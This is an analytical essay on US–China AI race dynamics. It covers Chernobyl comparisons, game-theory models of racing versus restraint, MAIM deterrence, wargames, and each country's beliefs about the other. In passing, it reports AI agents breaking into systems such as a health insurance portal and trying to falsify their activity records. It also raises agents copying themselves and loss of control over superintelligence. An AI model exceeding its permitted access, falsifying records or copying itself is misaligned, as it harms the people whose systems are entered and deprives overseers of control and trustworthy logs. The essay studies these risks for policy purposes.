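The argument does not separate the chance that an accident will start from the chance that officials will mishandle it. SARS and COVID-19 are evidence about mishandling. Chernobyl shows that secrecy can also cause an accident, since the operators did not know about defects that others had found. But where an AI accident starts depends heavily on who is building and testing the most capable systems, and in 2026 the publicly known break-ins mostly involved American companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI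 Safety Fellows* cites one of these break-ins, in which an OpenAI agent entered Australia's health insurance portal, as a glimpse of the risk to critical infrastructure. Drexel and Kelley concede that American leadership in AI brings "a high risk of costly failures", and that others can easily steal or copy a model and remove its safety features.

Their description of China as indifferent to AI safety is also out of date. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Chinese views on AI safety had shifted significantly in two years. China's AI safety association, which began work later, is less persuasive evidence of change because the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition that advises the government and represents China abroad, not an agency that governs AI.

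Concealment also occurs outside communist states. The Cipher Brief compares the confusion in Moscow after Chernobyl with the confusion in Washington after the 1954 Bravo hydrogen bomb test, and the Fukushima accident happened in Japan, a democracy.

Another reply concerns how Americans use the argument. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Drexel and Kelley among those whose talk of an arms race with China serves to justify abandoning proven safety rules. The warning about racing is fair, but it is rather hard on Drexel and Kelley, who urged American companies and the government to strengthen their own safety work.

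Li Zheng of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Chinese state think tank, also uses the Chernobyl comparison but finds the same faults in a different place. Li blames the worship of speed, the logic of an arms race and companies that disclose only what they choose. Li (2026), in *携手共防AI“切尔诺贝利时刻”* ("Jointly preventing AI's 'Chernobyl moment'"), criticises Washington for tying safety tests to American technological leadership. Li does not mention secrecy in the Chinese state, but the proposed remedies, such as standard safety reports and third-party evaluation, would apply equally to Chinese developers. Li rejects "crude" brakes on the technology, so the article supports shared testing rather than a slower pace.

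### Would an American accident give China the lead?

CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, which the policy site Just Security published on 10 March 2025, argues for caution on competitive grounds. It argues that a large AI accident would destroy public trust and lead the public to demand heavy regulation, which would stall American development and could let China overtake. The article therefore supports light oversight now, including a central system for reporting incidents, and opposes cuts to the government's AI Safety Institute.

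This gives people who want to win the race a reason to be careful, even if they don't care about cooperation. History partly supports this argument, since democracies appear to have reacted more strongly than other states after Chernobyl. But Just Security links Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, while Csereklyei found no worldwide effect. Electricity companies could burn coal instead, and they had cost reasons to do so. A government that regards AI as essential to its military has no such easy substitute, and might respond to an accident by making development more secret rather than stopping it.

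An accident can also have consequences outside the country where it happens, contrary to what the argument assumes. Italy gave up nuclear power after an explosion in the Soviet Union. If AI followed that pattern, a disaster in a Chinese laboratory could turn American voters against American companies, and each country would have a selfish reason to want the other's laboratories to be safe. The 2026 break-ins have not tested this, because they hurt nobody. They have led to a debate, though, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions a bipartisan proposal that could let the US government shut down dangerous systems.

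### Where the comparison fails

Reactors stay in place, and the Soviet Union kept the RBMK within its own republics, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* notes, so engineers knew where all the dangerous reactors were. After the accident they added neutron absorbers, changed the fuel, sped up the shutdown system and added the missing safety figure to a control-room display. An AI company can repair a model on its own servers much faster than engineers could modify those reactors. But it can't repair copies that have been stolen or downloaded, and an AI agent with enough access might copy itself.

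Outsiders could also catch the Soviet government because they could measure the radiation abroad and trace it to its source. An AI failure might look like an ordinary computer fault or the work of criminals, as it did in July 2026, when Hugging Face detected an attack but could not tell whose agents were behind it. Under the notification treaty, governments report the time and place of a nuclear accident. But an AI model might be built in one country, run on rented computers in another and do its damage in a third, leaving no obvious government to report it. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 faces the same difficulty, and the two governments must also decide which software failures are serious enough to report.

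People may draw the wrong lesson even from a disaster that everyone can see. Western nuclear professionals accepted the Soviet story of human error and told their own public that such an accident could not happen at home, according to Nuclear Engineering International. INSAG took six years to correct the emphasis on human error. The Soviet Union had made a similar mistake when it failed to act on the lessons of Three Mile Island about training operators and learning from mishaps. If an AI disaster happened in China, American developers could blame it on communism and change nothing, and Chinese developers could as easily blame an American one on greed. Investigators would need records of what the system did, but a company could withhold them, and OpenAI's agents have already tried to falsify such records.

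The people who drew lessons from Chernobyl had time to apply them, because the explosion destroyed one reactor and the others could still be made safer. An AI-assisted cyberattack would probably leave a similar opportunity, but an irreversible loss of control over AI might not.

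## Models and exercises: when does holding back pay?

The Chernobyl disaster prompted governments to act. To study whether two rivals would hold back before a disaster, researchers use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They also watch people act out imaginary AI races. In most of the models, a purely self-interested state should hold back if it thinks a disaster would be bad enough compared with what it could win by racing.

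### An illustration with invented numbers

Two states each decide whether to race towards a very powerful AI system or to hold back. A state that races alone wins a prize worth 10, and the other gets nothing. If both race or both hold back, each gets 5. If there is a disaster, neither state gets a prize and each loses an amount L. The chance of a disaster is 5% if both hold back, 20% if one races and 30% if both race.

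A lone racer has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing L, so its expected payoff is 8 − 0.2L. The other entries are calculated similarly.

| What a state does | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4.75 − 0.05L | −0.2L |
| Races | 8 − 0.2L | 3.5 − 0.3L |

If the other state holds back, racing adds 3.25 to the expected prize and 0.15L to the expected loss, so it is worthwhile only when L is below about 21.7. If the other state races, racing too adds 3.5 to the expected prize and 0.1L to the expected loss, so it is worthwhile whenever L is below 35. The two states are therefore playing one of three games, depending on the value of L.

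| L | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.25 | 6 | −2 | 0.5 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 30 | 3.25 | 2 | −6 | −5.5 | Do what the other does |
| 40 | 2.75 | 0 | −8 | −8.5 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

When L is below about 21.7, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both held back. A promise won't help, because each state gains by breaking it, but a penalty of more than 3.25 would remove the temptation to race alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people treat the competition as a prisoner's dilemma when they make the familiar argument that America can't stop because China won't.

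When L is between 21.7 and 35, the states are in an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma. It has two Nash equilibria, outcomes that neither state can improve on by changing its own choice alone: both hold back, or both race. Both states prefer the first, but a state should hold back only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. If L is 30, that likelihood must be at least 29%. If L is 25, it must be at least 67%. When L is above 35, a state should hold back even if the other races, because joining in would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 30%, and that added risk outweighs the extra prize.

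In a security dilemma, a country that tries to make itself safer makes others feel less safe, which can turn an assurance game into a race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, note that this happens especially when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. AI that finds flaws in software is a clear case, because both attackers and defenders can use it.

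Nobody can measure L, so states have to act on their estimates of it. If one state puts L at 15 and the other at 30, the first will race. The second will then race too, even though it believes that a race is far worse than mutual restraint. Convincing only one government of the danger may therefore not prevent a race.

The choice depends just as much on how likely a state thinks disaster is. If it thinks each chance of disaster is a tenth of the figure above, racing remains its better choice until L reaches about 322. Two advisers who agree on how terrible a disaster would be can therefore recommend opposite policies because they disagree on its probability. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey differed widely on the chance of catastrophe, so they would probably disagree about which game the two countries are playing.

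### Why it can be dangerous to know a rival's progress

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works properly, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

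The maximum, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 2, the strongest possible team's lead over the weakest is twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions. The model also includes enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

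| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capability, not even its own, must assume its chance of winning is average. Cutting precautions would improve that chance only slightly, and would make a disaster more likely in all the cases where the team would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut them. When everyone's capability is public, the leader knows how close its rival is and can be only as safe as its lead allows. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

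The last row shows an exception. Where enmity is low and skill matters little, it is safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. But in every case, it is safest when no team knows any capabilities, including its own.

For the United States and China, this suggests that news of a close race is itself a hazard. But the model is about knowledge of a rival's capability, and the two countries could still benefit from sharing other information. In an assurance game, a state needs to know whether its rival is holding back, and learning that it is makes restraint safer. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

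In the model, a team at full enmity can't rate a disaster as worse than a rival's victory, so it probably overstates the temptation to race for anyone who fears extinction. The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, which pushes the results the other way, because nobody yet knows how to do that.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of the technology, while a state that wins after pausing runs no such risk. Loss of control harms both states by an amount C, which can be much larger than the harm from defeat. If the victory is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges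 from 0 to 1 (winner takes everything). The odds of winning depend on the gap in capability between the states and on σ, the uncertainty of the technology.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds". In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust, an assurance game, each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In Subversion the more capable state pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it.

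For two equally capable states, the formulas give these switching points:

| Conditions | Both pausing becomes stable when C exceeds | Both racing stops being stable when C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

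Under the conditions in the first row, the two states will race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Someone who imagines a damaging accident from which people recover might well put C that low, but someone who imagines human extinction would presumably put it far above 8.9. A government that shared the second estimate would pause whatever its rival did.

The result changes when one state is ahead. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and the other conditions match the first row. The leader would then win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Once C passes about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between these values, the leader's pause gives its rival a chance to get ahead. American opponents of a one-sided pause fear this outcome, though in the model the leader still does better by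 pausing than by racing.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the call to prohibit superintelligence. In its "moratorium", one of the two pausing states always wins eventually, with perfect safety, so the scenario is closer to slow, careful development than to a stop. The 15% risk is a rough choice based on surveys of researchers.

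Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, so a moratorium may be closer than people think. Their evidence for this is weaker, consisting largely of open letters, American opinion polls and government measures from 2023 and 2024, such as the creation of safety institutes in Britain and the United States. In early 2025 the Trump administration sought to dismiss most of the federal employees who worked on AI. A stable moratorium would also require China's leaders to fear the technology, which American polls can't measure.

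At RAND, an American research institute, Abraham and colleagues use a simpler model. Two countries simultaneously choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. When the benefits of being first outweigh the perceived risks of speeding up, both tend to speed up. When the risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. One of the countries always builds AGI in this model, so it can't show whether an agreement not to build it would last. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a series of similar games to cover dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation. Root suggests that these dangers could create the conditions for cooperation.

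### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024 that reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and writes that "the free world's very survival" is at stake in the race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he wants the United States to build up a lead and then use part of it to make the technology safe. Under this plan, the lead would let the country slow down at the most dangerous moment, and its strength would let it oversee an international safety regime.

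Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out three more arguments for racing before they argue against it. First, safe AGI might cure diseases and make people much richer, so it would be better to have it sooner. Second, safety researchers need advanced AI systems to study, and perhaps to help with the research, so a slowdown would delay safety research too. Third, once AI systems can speed up AI research, a country that is slightly ahead could soon be far ahead.

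Racing can make sense even for a government that takes extinction seriously. Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose racing in *The Manhattan Trap*, but they give an example. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, and they consider Chinese domination as bad as losing control. They will then build it, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than 20%.

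The example's weak point is its assumption that the 20% stays fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races persuades its rival to do the same, so the belief that a race is inevitable can bring one about. If American restraint reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5%, the same calculation would favour restraint. Whether restraint would lower that chance depends on what the two countries believe about each other, which cannot be derived from any formal model.

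### Would a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner's plan needs a lead long enough to leave time for safety work. Katzke and Futerman point out that such a lead would alarm the other side. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, as some of its advocates hope, Beijing would have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. China might stay calm if it expected to win or tie, but then the race would be close and the US would have no lead to use for safety. Katzke and Futerman add that spies might steal the model, as they stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. Theft would eliminate the lead, while security good enough to prevent it would make an attack more tempting.

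This argument is strong against anyone who thinks superintelligence brings total military dominance, but it relies on governments believing that too. Rendall and colleagues doubt they do. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. That could change in a crisis, or if one country's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. Rendall and colleagues also warn of war by miscalculation. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

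The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. If he is right, winning the race would bring less advantage than Aschenbrenner believes, and there would also be less reason for a preventive war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt the advantage of winning, because a system that dominates rivals far behind it may not dominate one that is only slightly less advanced, and a close competitor can often catch up by copying or theft.

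Even a country that won without a war might not be able to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a very sudden jump in capability would bring dominance, because rivals would have time to respond to a gradual one. The prospect of such a jump strengthens the military case for racing but also makes the race more dangerous. Control would be hardest after a sudden jump, since methods that worked on weaker systems might fail and researchers would have little time to find new ones.

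The claim that faster development helps safety research has a similar problem. Many safety researchers test whether a system is dangerous, but such a test is of little use if the developer can't risk stopping when the system fails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI. Some of the necessary work is political, such as passing laws or reaching an agreement with China on how to avoid a preventive war, and a more advanced model won't speed it up much.

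Another objection is political. Katzke and Futerman fear that whoever controlled an American superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China. A race would make this harder to prevent, because the project would be hurried and secret. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's argument relied on Washington wanting a safety regime once it was ahead. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would do what people intended.

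### Do these arguments make restraint the better choice?

They show that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, but that alone doesn't show that a self-interested state should hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the competition is a trust dilemma if there is a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval at home. But this follows only if the disaster is extremely bad compared with victory. In the illustration above, a lone racer creates a 20% chance of disaster, which is far from negligible, yet the game is still a prisoner's dilemma unless the loss from disaster is more than twice the value of the whole prize. Katzke and Futerman believe the disaster would be bad enough, but a government that disagrees has no reason to accept their conclusion.

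Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables, starting with a prisoner's dilemma. If only one state races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. They first lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risks of a race, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring domination, and they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

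In the strict sense they are right, but racing is still never the worse choice in that table. Both choices bring 3 if the other state holds back, and racing is better if the other state races. Holding back would be the better response to a rival's restraint only if racing alone brought less than 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say their numbers are crude and leave out the possibility that extinction would be far worse than a rival's victory. They also propose agreements with strong penalties, which would lower the payoff for racing alone. Under the payoffs in their table, a cautious government doesn't have enough reason to trust its rival without a penalty or a much greater fear of disaster.

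Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries have a reason to publish what they learn about keeping AI under control even if they don't trust each other, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state could do the same with safety research even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that the research didn't also help its rival build more powerful systems.

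These papers share authors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote both *Against racing to AGI* and the 2026 paper on the triple risk, and Dung also co-wrote the paper by Roussel and colleagues that models a moratorium. The papers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among researchers working separately.

Other security specialists are less sure that racing is the main problem. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays by writers who disagree about whether the greatest risk comes from the race or from the uncertain period before AGI arrives. In it, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable, while Miles Brundage warns that uncontrolled competition invites disaster. Kreps's position makes some sense if uncertainty causes miscalculation, because a shorter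 period of uncertainty would leave less time for a mistake. But each side could also be most afraid during the last stage of a race.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and develop defences against an adversary's AI, whatever the pace of progress, rather than choose between racing and slowing down. In the illustration, this would lower L by making a disaster less damaging, but a government that felt better protected might also be more willing to race.

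### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks proposed a different way to prevent a race, together with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both urged Washington to compete harder in AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes an arrangement called mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, starting with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bombing data centres only as a last resort. Since every country would expect this, none would try to build superintelligence.

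The paper warns against trusting governments to be careful in a race. Its concern is that officials would accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, as some people in the Cold War preferred the risk of nuclear war to defeat.

In the illustration, MAIM would reduce the lone racer's prize. If the threat of sabotage cut the prize from 10 to 5, a lone racer could expect 4 − 0.2L, which at any value of L is less than the 4.75 − 0.05L it would get by holding back with its rival. This would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each state would still need some confidence in the other but would have no reason to race if the other held back. But the threat would have to be believable, and carrying it out could start a war, a risk the illustration leaves out.

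Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage would remain possible. Companies and governments will probably use AI to protect large AI projects much better in future. Even countries at war have carried out few cyberattacks with very serious effects. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only bombing would be left, and a government might bomb the wrong place, for example because its rival had hidden the real project elsewhere.

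Such a threat deters only leaders who already take superintelligence seriously. A government that expects no great danger and no great advantage from AI won't understand why its rival would risk war over a data centre, and may ignore the threat. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about preventive war apply here too. If China and the United States are unlikely to attack each other over AI, both Katzke and Futerman's warning of war and the threat MAIM relies on become less credible.

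MAIM would also be hard to maintain for long. Better chips and more efficient methods may eventually let developers train dangerous systems without huge data centres, leaving no obvious target. Governments might also build AI systems to fight their rivals' systems, which could encourage the power-seeking behaviour that safety researchers want to prevent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still see some use for deterrence. It might delay the most dangerous systems for a while, which would allow time to develop safeguards and negotiate. They can't say whether the risk of nuclear war is higher under MAIM or in a race without it. Deterrence looks most useful as an emergency measure, when there is strong evidence that one side is about to gain total dominance or cause a catastrophe.

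### What people do when they play these games

Formal models show what rational players would do, while role-playing exercises show how real people act under time pressure, with incomplete information and colleagues who disagree with them. The best-known exercise about an AI race is Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI companies and decide how to develop and use increasingly powerful systems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes what the organisers saw in 43 games over four years.

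The players sometimes reached international agreements, but had trouble making them last. In another result, cited by Katzke and Futerman, countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that a country may feel justified in attacking if no treaty protects its independence once a rival has such powerful AI. This supports the fear of preventive war more than it supports Rendall and colleagues' doubts, although ordering an attack in a game has far milder consequences than ordering one in real life.

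The 43 games are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than for estimating how often it would, because the evidence comes from the organisers' observations rather than a controlled experiment. The game also assumes that AI will eventually transform the world, so players can't dismiss that prospect as science fiction, whereas real leaders might.

In *Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, 214 national security experts worked in teams to decide how to respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The researchers then gave the same crisis to language models. The models' decisions broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive and changed considerably when the researchers altered the scenario. The results offer some evidence about how a crisis between the two countries might escalate, but little about whether either would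 slow its AI development, because the participants did not have to make that choice.

Most participants in such exercises are Western, which is a serious problem when the question is what China would do. A British or American player in the role of a Chinese leader has to guess how that leader thinks. If Western players expect China to cheat, they will make it cheat in the exercise, and the result will seem to confirm what they already believed. In an assurance game this could do harm, because a government that wrongly expects its rival to race has a reason to race itself.

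Language models are a poor substitute for the missing Chinese players. Lamparth and colleagues found that they don't reliably behave like human experts, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a separate 2024 study in which such models showed a worrying tendency towards nuclear escalation. A better test would have Chinese and American specialists play their own countries, then swap countries and play again. If the Americans attacked more often when playing China than the Chinese specialists did when playing China, the organisers could measure how far each side misjudges the other.

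## What each side's experts believe about the other's intentions

A race can start from a false belief about a rival's intentions. Many American AI experts believe that China will never slow down, that it is racing to superintelligence and that its safety talk is tactical. Many people in China believe that Americans use safety warnings to hold their country back. Each of these beliefs is partly true, but people in both countries draw conclusions from them that the evidence doesn't support.

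### Would China refuse to slow down?

Some people at American AI companies treat it as settled that China would refuse to slow down. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast episode from late 2025, host Nathan Labenz describes policy discussions at a Berkeley conference, some of them with technical staff from frontier developers. He says many people there assumed that China would never slow down, and some assumed that it didn't care about AI safety. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technologist at the Asia Society, says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an interviewer they would like to slow down, but that China would then win the race, which Graylin calls "complete BS".

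Neither Labenz nor Graylin reports anyone citing a case where China rejected a joint slowdown. The belief seems to come from general reasoning about races, in which nobody expects a rival to stop first.

Graylin replies that China already regulates AI more than the United States or even Europe does. He says China's cyberspace regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before release, and that developers are liable for harm to society. This shows that Beijing is willing to hold back a product. But the rules he describes mostly concern what companies offer the public, not how powerful a model they may train. Graylin also says that regulation "really hasn't slowed them down that much". He means to reassure Americans that rules wouldn't slow them much either, but if he is right, the Chinese rules are poor evidence that China would accept a slower pace.

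Amodei's position has since become more complicated. In a September 2026 essay, he wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). That proposal makes sense only if he thinks China might agree. President Trump played down calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

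### Is China racing to superintelligence?

During the Biden administration, some officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead nobody could reverse. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds a similar view and fears that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the country permanently subservient. Sheehan thinks the prisoner's dilemma is real but doubts that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. He says nuclear security specialists find such an advantage very hard to believe in.

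Most specialists say China's leaders don't share Bessent's theory, which would give them a strong reason to race. Sheehan says Xi Jinping sees AI as an aid to a huge number of industries, whereas Americans interpret every new result as a sign of whether AGI is near. Brian Tse, founder of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, similarly told Labenz that Chinese developers care more about practical applications than about when AGI will arrive. Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering compares the competition to a marathon with a blurred finishing line. According to Ma Jun's report in *Global Times*, Wu told a conference in January 2026 that the winner would be whoever spread AI through the economy most efficiently, not whoever made a breakthrough.

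Official plans fit this description. Transformer reports that the AI+ plan, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 contains only a cautious promise to explore ways of developing general AI. The government had also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project on the American model would require.

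Chinese companies' ambitions go beyond their government's plans. Graylin thinks at most one or two Chinese laboratories share the American attitude to AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot name AGI as their goal, and that others have talked to investors about recursive self-improvement. A leaked transcript of an investors' meeting in May 2026 shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is committed to building AGI. Thompson also reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention. Even if Graylin's count is right, a single company could build a dangerous system.

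Chorzempa adds that these companies see themselves as fast followers. They expect American laboratories to solve the hard problems of safety and security, and plan to build on the results. If so, an American slowdown would probably slow them a little too, though it would also give them a chance to catch up.

AGI can also mean something more modest in Chinese. The usual term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could describe any system with uses in many industries. A technician at Moonshot told Lingua Sinica that AGI would be the point at which AI could do his job as well as he could. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao both argue that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world.

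Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab links these differences to what each country already has. Americans have plenty of chips and expect a sudden intelligence explosion in software, while the Chinese have a strong robotics industry and expect slower progress through machines that learn from the world. She warns that neither country is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

The main weakness in the specialists' reassuring account is that China's practical approach may come from scarcity. Kwan Yee Ng, who works with Tse at Concordia, says it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to rely entirely on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. Moonshot technicians also cited limited compute as a reason not to study the dangers of superintelligence. With more chips, Chinese laboratories might build larger models and become more ambitious. There is good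 evidence that Beijing was not running a crash programme for superintelligence in early 2026, but very little about what it would do if it had enough chips and money for one.

A dispute about chips shows how hard it is to separate what China wants to do from what it is able to do. In 2025 China refused to buy Nvidia's H20, a chip the Trump administration had made available again. Labenz argues that a country in an all-out race would have bought every chip it could get. Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* treats the refusal as a bargaining tactic, timed for trade talks and meant to win permission to buy better chips. China was asking Washington at the time to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component that advanced AI chips need, which makes its apparent indifference hard to believe. But the request doesn't prove that China is racing to superintelligence, because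 it would need the same memory to put ordinary AI into its factories and hospitals.

### Is China's safety talk tactical?

Some American critics think that Chinese calls for caution are meant to slow the United States down. After Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese scientists to Capitol Hill in April 2026, Doug Kelly, the chief executive of the American Edge Project, said Chinese propaganda was intended to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. He said lawmakers like Sanders were falling for it by calling for more regulation. Transformer, which quotes him, notes that Meta funds his group and that the group campaigns against state AI laws, so Kelly too has an interest in the outcome.

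The evidence is better for a milder version of the charge. ChinaTalk argues that Beijing wants to redefine AI safety because it thinks leaving the definition to Washington and Berkeley would give up a competitive advantage. A government can do that and still fear AI, though its fears may be different.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made those fears fairly clear in an essay published on 13 September 2026. According to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, he wrote that adversaries' abuse of AI could "directly threaten China's political security". He was referring to "hostile forces" that use AI to spread political rumours and foreign intelligence agencies that use it to collect secrets. As a security minister writing in a Chinese regulator's magazine, Chen has every reason to mean what he says about threats to the Party's rule.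 An American who regards extinction as the central problem of AI safety might still call the essay empty because, as Thorbecke observes, it doesn't mention human extinction.

Tse argues that Chinese safety work should be taken seriously. Concordia counted about 31 groups in China that had published papers on AI safety, and Tse describes national standards and company frameworks that cover catastrophic risks. He knows both countries well, having worked with the Beijing Academy of AI and advised OpenAI on releasing its early language models. Concordia advises Chinese government bodies and companies, which gives him unusual access but also a reason to present their work favourably.

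The technicians whom the Lingua Sinica writer met were dealing with a narrower kind of safety. One developer said the main difficulty was stopping the company's own agents from hacking websites, and the team had borrowed from METR's work to do it. Technicians at Moonshot, however, called AI safety research "overrated". The remark was probably sincere, because the companies wanted to impress their visitors, several of whom came from countries where it would sound reckless.

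China's emphasis on spreading AI gives it a selfish reason to want some kinds of safety. Wu argues that the public won't dare to use AI without knowing how safe it is, and that power companies and banks need to know what an error would cost and who would be liable. These concerns give companies a good reason to prevent failures that customers notice, but much less reason to study models that might deceive their makers, since customers might not notice the deception until it was too late.

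### What American companies gained from the race story

Many of the people who warned Washington about a Chinese threat had a commercial interest in doing so. In 2017, Transformer reports, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, while testifying about a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that regulating facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill to require safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission on the government's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its request for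 looser copyright rules on training data.

Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tight chip controls to keep China from getting ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, so the race probably had little to do with how either company reached its view. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research institute New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

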